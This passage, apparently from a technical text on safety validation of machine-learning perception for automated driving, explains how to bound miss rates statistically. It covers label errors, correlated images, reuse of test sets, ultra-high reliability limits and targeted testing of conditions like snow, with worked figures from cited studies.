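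The unseen share is not itself an error rate, because the component may recognise many signs in conditions it has never met. To connect the two, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a classifier's accuracy into a part for well-supported conditions and a part for the rest. Applied to misses, with a rate of 0.001 in the conditions that the sample contains and an unknown rate q in the others, this gives

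p = 0.9973 × 0.001 + 0.0027 × q

If the component misses every sign in an unseen condition, p is 0.0037, which exceeds the limit. The component meets the limit if q is at most about 0.37, so an engineer has to show only that it recognises roughly two thirds of the signs in unseen conditions. This is a modest requirement compared with its performance in normal conditions, but it is still a claim about images that nobody has tested.

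The estimate also has a margin of error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n in the least favourable domain. With 10,000 images, this is a typical error of 0.008, four times the limit for the stop-sign component. In such domains, conditions that appear only once or twice make up a large part of the sample, so an engineer who finds only 27 such conditions can expect a much smaller error.

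A guarantee that holds for every domain requires a very large sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound from earlier work, under which the probability that the unseen share exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), where n is the sample size. For an ε of 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence, n must be about three million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator is consistent for every distribution, in the sense that the ratio of the estimate to the true share approaches one as the sample grows. For example, if no condition appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, although the true share may not be.

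A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one condition. If the 10,000 images are sorted only by snow and light, they fall into four groups. None of these is likely to contain only one image, so the estimate is likely to be zero. With twenty attributes, most images may be unique, which would bring the estimate close to one. Pal and colleagues show this effect in data from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing the data by activity alone gave 14 states, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and also adding movement intensity gave 78. The share of the data in poorly supported states rose with each division. The uniformity hypothesis gives some guidance on which divisions to make, because a new combination matters only if the component's miss rate in it could differ from the rate in combinations already tested.

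Pal and colleagues' most striking result needs similar care. In both the sensor data and a set of 275 hospital admissions, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. But the sensor data were divided especially finely, and 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes would leave few codes with five examples. They also calculated the shares from observed frequencies, which assign no probability to states that never appeared, so the 95 per cent figure measures only how thinly the data support the observed states.

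Video can distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If the vehicle records thirty frames of the only sign with a garland, the garland appears thirty times instead of once and is not counted in f₁. An engineer should therefore count signs, or even journeys, rather than frames. The calculation also assumes that the sample comes from actual use in every season.

The method also cannot reveal an attribute that nobody listed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes inputs that lie inside an ODD only because its description lacks a parameter that would exclude them. In a count of conditions, these inputs would look like ordinary examples of a familiar condition.

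### Human categories and the network's behaviour

The missing parameter may be one that no person would think of. Ryan and McDermid warn in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that safety engineers describe a domain in human terms, such as weather, road layout and road users, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so its errors need not follow the same divisions. They show street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus, and point out that fog and rain are difficult for people but may not be difficult for a network. In their view, a more detailed description and more data will at best close a few gaps, and may create false confidence.

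The effect of an unlisted attribute depends on how the engineer obtained the sample. Suppose the component misses a fifth of stop signs in front of red brick walls, and such signs make up one image in 100. These misses alone reach the limit of 0.002. If nobody has listed wall colour as an attribute, a simulator may show every sign in front of grey concrete, so the test will not reveal these misses, and weighting the results by weather and light will not help. A random sample of real journeys, however, contains red walls as often, on average, as they occur in use. It therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate even if nobody works out what the missed signs have in common. Ryan and McDermid's objection is thus serious for modelled and re-weighted samples, where it casts doubt on the uniformity hypothesis, but it does not undermine a random sample from operation.

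They also cite a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the crash in detail. The road was dry and lit, it was part of a mapped test route, and Uber allowed testing at night. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next three seconds, it switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never identified her as a pedestrian.

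These changing labels fit Ryan and McDermid's argument, since a person would have had little trouble recognising someone with a bicycle. But the software also discarded the record of her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, and predicted that she would stay where she was. Engineers had designed it that way, and Uber later changed it. The software also gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, and unless it continuously classified them as pedestrians, it could not predict that they would cross. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A more careful description of the domain would have included people who cross between crosswalks, which is an obvious human category. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone,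 and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The crash therefore supports improving human descriptions at least as much as it supports replacing them.

Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the human description of the domain for designing the network, then examining the trained network to find out where it actually works. Safety engineers would compare the described domain with the one in which the network works, and look for measures elsewhere in the system that make the gaps harmless. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. During operation, a monitor would detect situations outside the domain in which the network works, instead of only those that people find difficult.

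For the stop-sign component, such an examination might reveal the red walls, which the engineer could then add to the list of attributes with their own weight and miss rate. This requires translating the network's internal distinctions into terms that people can use, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible that is. The result might also soon be out of date, because retraining can change the conditions in which the network works, and the engineers would then have to revise their safety measures too.

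## What a count of test errors can prove

After counting the component's misses in a sample that represents the ODD, an engineer can calculate a confidence bound on the miss rate in operation. The calculation is short and exact, but the result can be badly wrong if some labels are incorrect, if many images show the same sign, or if developers have already used the images to improve the component.

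### The exact bound

If the component misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of k or fewer misses in n images is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

The chance of seeing so few errors falls as the true error rate p rises. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, which is one minus the confidence level. It is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose the component misses two signs in about 3,150 images, a measured rate of about 0.0006. If the true rate were 0.002, two or fewer misses would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 0.002.

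*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the same reasoning in its test for automated driving. If the true error rate were above the tolerable rate, the test would very probably have produced more errors. So when it produces this few, either the rate is acceptable or something extremely unlikely has happened.

If the component makes no errors at all, only the term for i = 0 remains. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

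n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this is the earlier formula for driving hours without a dangerous event, with images in place of hours. At 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs about 3/p images without an error:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free images at 95 per cent | Error-free images at 99.99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (the stop-sign target) | 1,497 | 4,601 |
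| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 9.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 9.2 billion |

Increasing confidence takes fewer extra images than showing that an error is rarer. An engineer can cut the risk of a wrong conclusion from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 with about three times as many images, because n depends on the logarithm of α. Showing that the error rate is ten times lower always takes ten times as many.

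For the same reason, accepting less confidence does little to make very low rates easier to prove. The car industry sometimes uses only 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At that level, 347 images without a miss would be enough for the stop-sign target, but a component exactly at the limit would pass half the time. A rate of one in a billion would still require almost 700 million images.

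### How many misses a good component may have

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest images, but it is also the easiest for a good component to fail. A component with a true miss rate of 0.001, half the limit, would get through 4,601 images without a miss only about one time in 100. Even with a true miss rate of 0.0001, it would fail more than a third of the time.

With a larger sample, a component can miss some signs and still pass. Kläs and colleagues calculate how many for 100,000 images with stop signs, a miss rate limit of 0.002 and 99.99 per cent confidence. A component exactly at the limit would miss about 200 signs on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. By their figures, a component must have fewer than 149 misses to pass, though the exact bound allows up to 149. At 95 per cent confidence, it could have up to 176.

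With 99.99 per cent confidence, the permitted number of misses grows with the sample as follows:

| Images | Misses allowed | Highest measured rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,601 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 149 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,835 | 0.0018 |

The component whose true error rate is 0.001 would pass the test on 10,000 images about 7 per cent of the time and would almost always pass the test on 100,000 images. A manufacturer therefore has both a commercial reason and a safety reason to test more than the minimum.

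Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing the sample size so that both kinds of mistake are unlikely. Let p₀ be the limit and p the rate the engineer expects, and let z₁ and z₂ be standard normal quantiles for the risk of rejecting a component with rate p and the risk of accepting one with rate p₀. Then

n ≥ (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

If the limit is an error rate of 0.002 and the component's expected rate is 0.001, a test needs about 47,600 images to keep the risk of rejecting a component with the expected rate to 5 per cent and the risk of accepting one at the limit to 0.01 per cent. If the expected rate is 0.0018, the test needs about 1.4 million images, mainly because the required number is divided by the square of the gap between the two rates, which is now 25 times smaller. Improving such a component may be cheaper than proving that it narrowly meets the limit.

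The engineer has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of misses before the test begins. Suppose the plan is to test 1,497 images and accept no misses, at 95 per cent confidence. The component misses one, so the engineer extends the test to 2,370 images, where one miss is acceptable, and then, after a second miss, to about 3,150, where two are. Each rule on its own would accept a component whose true miss rate is exactly at the permitted limit 5 per cent of the time. Together, they accept it more than 9 per cent of the time, because it has three chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues warn of this inflation when they rule out extending a failed driving test. They list sequential testing among the legitimate ways to shorten a driving test. In a sequential test, the engineer may check the results several times but sets stricter rules for each check in advance.

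### Wrong labels

A label error, meaning a wrong reference answer in the test data, can make a component look better or worse than it is. If an annotator labels a red advertisement as a stop sign, a component that correctly reports no stop sign is counted as missing one. This makes the test too strict, which is a nuisance but not dangerous.

The dangerous case is when the annotator and the component both overlook a stop sign, for example because snow covers most of it. The annotator records "no stop sign", the component's answer agrees with that label, and nobody counts a miss. If engineers collect the test images by searching for the label "stop sign", the image will not be in the test at all.

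Kläs and colleagues split the true misses into those that the test counts and those that it does not:

p = P(missed and counted) + P(missed and not counted)

The first probability cannot exceed the rate of counted misses. The second cannot exceed the rate of label errors, because a miss escapes the count only if its label is wrong. Therefore

p ≤ p_observed + p_label

where p_observed is the upper bound calculated from the counted misses.

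With a label error rate of 0.001, half of the limit of 0.002 is gone before the test begins. The counted misses now have to support a rate of 0.001, at which 100,000 images would contain about 100 misses. To pass at 99.99 per cent confidence, the component must have fewer than 64, according to Kläs and colleagues, instead of fewer than 149. (The exact bound again admits one more.)

This bound is pessimistic because it treats every label error as a hidden miss. Images that are difficult for annotators are usually also difficult for the network, so Kläs and colleagues reject the more lenient assumption that the component misses signs no more often in wrongly labelled images than in others. Under that assumption, label errors would hardly matter. The true share of label errors that hide a miss probably lies between what these two assumptions imply. If the engineer could show that at most half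 of them do, the component could have 106 misses, but showing this would require carefully rechecking the images that people find hard to label.

The label error rate is itself an estimate. Suppose an engineer checks 10,000 labels and finds ten errors. The measured rate is 0.001, but the upper bound is about 0.0017 at 95 per cent confidence and about 0.0028 at 99.99 per cent. The higher bound exceeds the whole limit, so no test result could meet the limit at that confidence. To establish a label error rate of 0.001 at 99.99 per cent confidence, the engineer would have to check 9,206 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. Strictly, either of the two bounds being added could be wrong, so each needs slightly more than 99.99 per cent confidence for their sum to have 99.99 per cent.

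Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating label errors from repeated labelling or from how often several annotators agree. These methods work well for accidental slips but less well for the snowy sign, because two annotators who both overlook it will agree. A later image of the same sign at close range, or a map that records where the signs are, might be a better reference.

Re-examining only the images that the component apparently got wrong is a quick way to remove the red advertisements from the count. It does not reveal signs that the component missed and the labels also omit, so the engineer must still add the rate of overlooked signs.

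More test images reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they do not make the labels more accurate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a count of test errors cannot establish a miss rate below 0.001, however many images are tested. For a target of one in a million, fewer than one label in a million could be wrong, and most annotators could not guarantee that accuracy.

### Many images of the same sign

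The binomial calculation treats every image as an independent draw. Suppose the 100,000 images show only 5,000 different signs, with 20 images of each. A classifier that misses a sign in one image is more likely to miss it in the others, so the total number of misses varies much more from one test to the next than the calculation assumes.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, which they meet when they interview several people in the same household. If m is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign, the variance of the total number of misses is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent images. The sample is therefore about as informative as an independent sample of size

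n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 images per sign and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 100,000 images give about as much information as 9,500 independent ones. A correlation this high is plausible. It was 0.47 in the earlier example, where one sign in ten was partly hidden and the component missed half of the images of those signs.

The effect on the permitted number of misses is severe. The following figures apply the exact bound to the effective sample size and then scale the result back up to 100,000 images, which is an approximation:

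| Correlation between images of one sign | Effective sample size | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 149 |
| 0.1 | about 34,500 | about 113 |
| 0.5 | about 9,500 | about 42 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 |

Taking more images of the same signs hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 to 100 images of each sign raises the total from 100,000 to 500,000, but raises the effective sample size only from about 9,500 to about 9,900. However many images are taken of these signs, the effective size can't exceed 10,000. Adding another 5,000 signs with 20 images each would double the effective size from about 9,500 to about 19,000.

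Nobody knows the correlation in advance, and the test gives only a poor estimate of it. If the component misses 40 images, and these belong to two signs, the correlation appears to be close to 1, but an estimate from two signs is almost worthless. A cautious engineer can avoid estimating it by choosing one image of each sign at random and ignoring the rest. The exact bound then applies to the 5,000 chosen images, but the test becomes hard to pass. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the component must not miss any of them to pass, and even with a true miss rate of 0.0001 it would fail about four times in ten.

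Even with one image per sign, the errors may not be independent. If the vehicle photographed all 5,000 signs on a few journeys with the same slightly dirty lens, the lens may cause misses at many different signs. The engineer should then treat each journey, rather than each sign, as the independent unit.

As a rough guide, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that two frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. They acknowledge that this is ad hoc. The assumption is plausible for the position of other road users, who move and come into view as the car advances. It seems too optimistic for the stop sign, because snow or a dirty lens lasts for the whole approach.

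### Using the test images more than once

A bound also requires that the component does not depend on the test images. Kläs and colleagues therefore insist on unseen data, which developers have not used to train or optimise the model. Keeping the images out of the training set is not enough, because developers could still use them to optimise the model.

Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the component, tests each on the same 1,497 images and keeps one that has no misses. If every version has a true miss rate of 0.002, each has a 5 per cent chance of having no misses in the test. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one version has no misses would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. In practice, the versions tend to miss the same signs, so the chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

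A test about twice as large solves this problem, as long as the team finishes all 20 versions before looking at any results. The engineer divides the permitted risk of 5 per cent by 20, a step known as a Bonferroni correction, and tests each version at 99.75 per cent confidence. That takes 2,993 images without a miss instead of 1,497.

Correcting for what developers learn from the results is much harder. Suppose the component misses every sign in the 300 rare conditions, such as garlands and mattresses, that each occur in one stop-sign image in 100,000. If it misses no other signs, its true miss rate is 0.003. In a random sample of 10,000 images, it misses about 30 signs and fails the test.

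The developers look at the 30 images, photograph more signs with garlands and mattresses, and retrain the network without using any of the test images. The new version recognises all the signs in the sample, so the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on its miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. But the network still misses signs in the roughly 270 conditions that the sample did not contain. Its true miss rate has fallen only to 0.0027, nine times the supposed upper bound.

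The developers were right to study the misses and retrain the component, but they should not have used the same images both to find its weaknesses and to prove that few remained. A team can avoid this mistake by keeping one set of images for development and another that it opens only for the final test. If the component fails that test and the developers examine the results, those images become development data and the next version needs a new test set. At 100,000 images per attempt, this can become expensive, so it makes sense to begin the final test only when results on the development set suggest that the component will pass comfortably.

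Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a related problem with repairing conventional software. A programmer who removes one fault may introduce another, with no limit on how much worse it could be. In their view, the only way to become confident that a repair has done no harm is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The argument applies at least as strongly to a neural network, because retraining can change its answers to images unrelated to the original misses. Test results for the old version therefore do not establish a bound for the new one.

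### Errors too rare to test for

For a limit of 0.002, all these requirements are demanding but feasible. Some systems have limits millions of times lower. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil aircraft, and one of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements like the one for aircraft prompted them to write the paper. They do not consider such numbers absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

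They ask what an observer should believe about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give an even chance of another thousand without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires first observing a billion, or about 114,000 years. The conventional zero-error bound requires a similarly impractical test, since it takes three billion failure-free hours to establish a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95 per cent confidence. A strong and well-founded prior belief could shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from that belief.

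Littlewood and Strigini do not expect debugging to close the gap either. They report test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. But total testing time grew faster, from 22 times the mean time to failure to 70 times. This happens because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

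In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait for one failure. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester would wait an average of more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

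Another approach is to extrapolate from successful debugging. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell to 0.0008 after developers removed six faults. On a curve fitted to the data, it reached the required level of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 faults had been removed. But even if the curve remained accurate that far beyond the data, which nobody could check, finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

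Butler and Finelli allow one exception, where testing takes less time because the system receives inputs rarely and a tester can run them much faster than they arrive in operation. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time control systems receive many inputs a second and testers must also determine whether each answer is right.

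An image classifier partly fits the exception, because a computer that processes 1,000 stored images a second could get through three billion in about 35 days. The obstacle is obtaining three billion independent images with correct labels. Even if an annotator needed ten seconds to decide whether an image contained a stop sign, labeling them all would take more than eight million hours.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes IEC 61508, the general standard on the safety of electronic control systems. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

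### Driving distances and labelled frames

Kalra and Paddock apply the zero-error formula to whole vehicles. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show at 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles have no higher a death rate, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, less than half a per cent of the distance required.

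As with the stop signs, this minimum assumes perfect performance. Vehicles exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the distance without a death, and vehicles ten times as safe would still fail to do so about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculate the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent. If x is the number of deaths observed, its standard deviation is about √x, so the relative margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96/√x. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. Safer vehicles would take even longer to reach 96 deaths. The same calculation for a stop-sign component with a miss rate of 0.001 requires 96 misses and about 96,000 images.

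More frequent events take fewer miles to test for. The human rate for reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But Google's cars had already had two crashes with injuries, so a test with no failures was no longer possible for them.

The figures in years depend on the size of the fleet. If 5,000 vehicles each drove 100 miles a day in commercial service, they would cover 275 million miles in about 18 months. Their record could support a claim about deaths that no test fleet of a hundred cars could, but only after the public had taken the risk. If the manufacturer updated the software during those months, the record would also combine different versions, and the bound would not strictly apply to any of them.

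Gottschalk and colleagues extend the calculation from miles to labelled camera frames. They start with traffic deaths in Germany in 2019, which correspond to at least 250 million kilometres of driving per death, and then apply a chain of factors:

| Factor | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
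| Factor for statistical confidence | 3 (95 per cent) | 9.2 (99.99 per cent) |
| How much safer than human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the risk allotted to perception | one half | one tenth |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

Only the confidence factor comes from statistical theory. Several of the others are described in the text as ad hoc, and together they make the highest result more than 10,000 times the lowest, so the upper end is of little use as a forecast. The lower end is more informative because it is unattainable even with every factor at its most favourable value. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage of 2019, labelling that much data would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. (The text gives 51,800 trillion euros for the worst case, but the listed factors multiply to ten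 times as much.) Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly 100.

100,000 images are enough for the stop-sign component, while Gottschalk and colleagues arrive at trillions of frames, mainly because they want direct evidence about deaths, free of assumptions. They even include frames without other road users, because some fatal accidents with automated driving systems began in situations that people would have considered harmless. But the stop-sign target of 0.002 depends on the estimates that link a missed sign to a severe collision, and no number of test images can confirm those estimates.

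## Testing the conditions that provoke the error

Most images in a random sample show clean, well-lit signs, and the component recognises nearly all of them. Targeted validation tests the component mainly under conditions that trigger the target error, such as snow or a low sun. It usually finds weaknesses with far fewer images than random sampling. But engineers cannot use its results to calculate the probability of the error in operation unless they also know how often those conditions occur and how often the component makes the error without them.

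### From a list of causes to an error rate

Testing begins with a list of the ways the error could arise. Following ISO 21448, Abrecht and colleagues describe a chain of causes in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in the network, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In one of their examples, the training images lacked a certain kind of stop sign, so the network fails to recognise it on the road. In another, the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to confuse the network. Both can cause the network to miss a stop sign, but they differ in how often they occur and what would prevent them.

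Engineers can make the list of conditions more systematic by combining properties of the scene with a fixed set of guide words. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes one such method, CV-HAZOP, in which combining "light source intensity" with the guide word "more" suggests overexposed objects. For a stop sign, "distance" with "more" would suggest a sign only a few pixels wide, and "contrast" with "less" would suggest a red sign in front of a red wall.

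Engineers must then turn each cause into a triggering condition that people can recognise in an image. "Snow" is too vague, because it could mean snow on the sign, in the air or on the road. "Snow covers at least a tenth of the sign" is clearer. They also need the probability of encountering the condition in operation. Putze and colleagues call this probability the condition's occurrence, a term that ISO 21448 uses but does not formally define. They point out that an earlier risk study simulated two triggering conditions without considering how often either occurs.

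A team can get images of snowy signs by photographing real ones in winter, staging scenes on a test track, adding snow to existing images or using a simulator. With any of these methods, the images have to resemble the snowy signs the vehicle would meet in operation. A team that takes all its photographs the morning after a blizzard will mostly photograph signs under thick snow, and may measure a miss rate far above the winter average.

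The last step is to measure the error rate in each slice and weight it by the slice's share of operation. Sahu and Carlan's network missed 3.33 per cent of the stop signs in a German collection of traffic-sign images, and 32.6 per cent after they added artificial snow to the images. If 1 per cent of signs in operation looked like the snowy ones, the overall miss rate would be 0.01 × 32.6 + 0.99 × 3.33, or about 3.6 per cent. At that share, snow barely changes the overall rate, though the tenfold increase in misses is a good reason to improve the network before winter.

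Sahu and Carlan propose a process for building a test set that exposes as many kinds of defect as possible, rather than one for estimating an error rate. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and light the test set covers, and add images where it falls short. They then check whether the network does worse on the new images, and can discard images that are too easy. These changes make the test set more demanding, but they also make its miss rate useless for weighting. Suppose the component misses 20 of 1,000 snowy signs, and the engineer discards half of the 980 images it got right. The measured miss rate rises from 2 to 3.9 per cent, although the component and the conditions are the same.

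### Where the gain comes from

Suppose that 1 per cent of stop-sign images in a mild region show signs partly covered by snow, and that the component misses only these signs. An engineer tests it on 3,000 independent images of snowy signs and finds no misses. With 95 per cent confidence, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the miss rate on snowy signs. Since these are 1 per cent of the images, the corresponding limit for the overall miss rate is 1 in 100,000.

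A random sample would need about 300,000 images to support the same bound, and about 3,000 of them would show snow. The targeted test needs only about 3,000 images, all showing snow, because the error is assumed to be impossible in the other 297,000 or so.

Now suppose that the component may also miss signs in ordinary conditions. The engineer tests 30,000 ordinary images and 3,000 snowy ones, again without a miss. Either bound could be wrong, so each needs 97.5 per cent confidence for the combined result to have 95 per cent. This raises the numerator of the zero-error formula from about 3 to 3.7:

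p ≤ 0.99 × 3.7/30,000 + 0.01 × 3.7/3,000 ≈ 0.00012 + 0.00001 = 0.00013

The result, 1.3 in 10,000, is thirteen times the earlier bound, although the engineer has tested eleven times as many images.

| Where misses may occur | Images tested, all without a miss | Bound on the overall miss rate at 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Only in snow | 3,000 snowy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Anywhere | 300,000 random | 1 in 100,000 |
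| Anywhere | 30,000 ordinary and 3,000 snowy | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Anywhere | 33,000 random | 0.9 in 10,000 |

A random sample of the same size would have given the engineer a slightly better bound. Analyzing both samples together improves the third bound to about 1.0 in 10,000, which is no better than the bound from the 30,000 ordinary images alone. To get back to about 1 in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 ordinary images. The whole gain in the first row comes from the assumption that misses occur only in snow.

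In some cases this kind of assumption is true by definition. The component cannot miss a stop sign in an image without one, so a test can leave out such images without overlooking any misses. Betschinske and colleagues make a similar exception for driving in conditions where the system is certain to be inactive. Otherwise, they warn against shortening a road test just because failures are correlated with a type of route. If all known misses occurred on mountain roads, the cause might be snow, but it might also be a dirty lens on the one car that drove there. A car with a dirty lens would be just as likely to miss signs in the lowlands.

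Past misses also give limited evidence about which conditions provoke the error. If ten randomly selected misses all involve snow, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 74 per cent of misses do, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. At a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, a fleet would have to record about a million stop-sign images to collect ten misses, and the engineer could then estimate the overall rate directly from those images. Misses by an earlier version of the component are easier to find, but retraining may have changed the conditions in which it fails.

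Even when misses may also occur without snow, testing 3,000 snowy images limits how much the bound rises if snow becomes more common. If the share of snowy signs rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the combined bound rises from 1.3 to 2.3 in 10,000. A random sample of 33,000 images taken at the 1 per cent share would contain only about 330 snowy signs. Bounding the error rates for snowy and other images separately would then give a combined bound of 12 in 10,000 at the 10 per cent share.

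### Slice results from two pedestrian detectors

Misses can be heavily concentrated in one slice of the test data. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They tested SMIRK's detector, a small YOLOv5 network, on a large set of simulated images and also reported results for slices they had chosen in advance. One slice contained pedestrians who touched the edge of the image as they entered or left the camera's view.

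| Pedestrians | Images | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135,139 | 191 | 0.14 per cent |
| At the edge of the image | 778 | 169 | 21.7 per cent |
| Elsewhere | 134,361 | 22 | 0.016 per cent |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the images account for 88 per cent of the misses. How often pedestrians appeared at the edge depended on the scripts that generated the scenes, so the overall rate of 0.14 per cent is weak evidence of the rate on a real street. If 5 per cent of pedestrian images in operation were of this kind, the rate would be 1.1 per cent, almost eight times as high.

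Many of these misses may be harmless, because a pedestrian who is just entering the picture will usually be easier to see a moment later. Borg and colleagues therefore also limited how often the detector could miss a pedestrian at least twice in five successive images. For pedestrians within 80 metres, they allowed this in at most 3 per cent of five-image sequences and measured it in 0.21 per cent.

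A second, independent test used new images that included children. The overall miss rate rose to 2.1 per cent, and 4,126 of the 4,255 misses were of children. Almost all the missed pedestrians were more than 80 metres away, outside the ODD, and the miss rate within 80 metres was again 0.14 per cent. The first test had included no children, so no breakdown of its results could have revealed the problem with distant children.

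CUBICS is a more recent method that keeps a separate, continually updated estimate for each combination of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tried it on a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 images recorded from real vehicles. The detector found about two thirds of the people in them:

| Conditions | People | Detected | Estimated probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 |
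| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 |

The estimates start from a weak prior, equivalent to one detection and one miss in each row, so the last estimate is 6/24 instead of 5/22. The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure because fewer than one person in 1,000 appeared in those conditions.

With only 22 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of detection in fog runs from about 8 to 45 per cent. Even the upper end is well below the result for clear days, so the lower detection rate in fog is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the calculation assumes that the 22 results are independent, and they may not be, because several of these people may have been standing in the same foggy street.

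The result for clear days is no better than the overall figure, so weather and light cannot explain most of the misses. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster in conditions their slices do not distinguish, such as dark clothing at night. They also note that missing someone nearby and fully visible is more serious than missing someone distant and mostly hidden.

They obtain an overall estimate by weighting each condition by how often it occurs. The average is again 0.653, but their measure of uncertainty is about 21 times as high as when they pool all the results. Pooling does not account for how little evidence there is for rare conditions or how uncertain their frequencies are.

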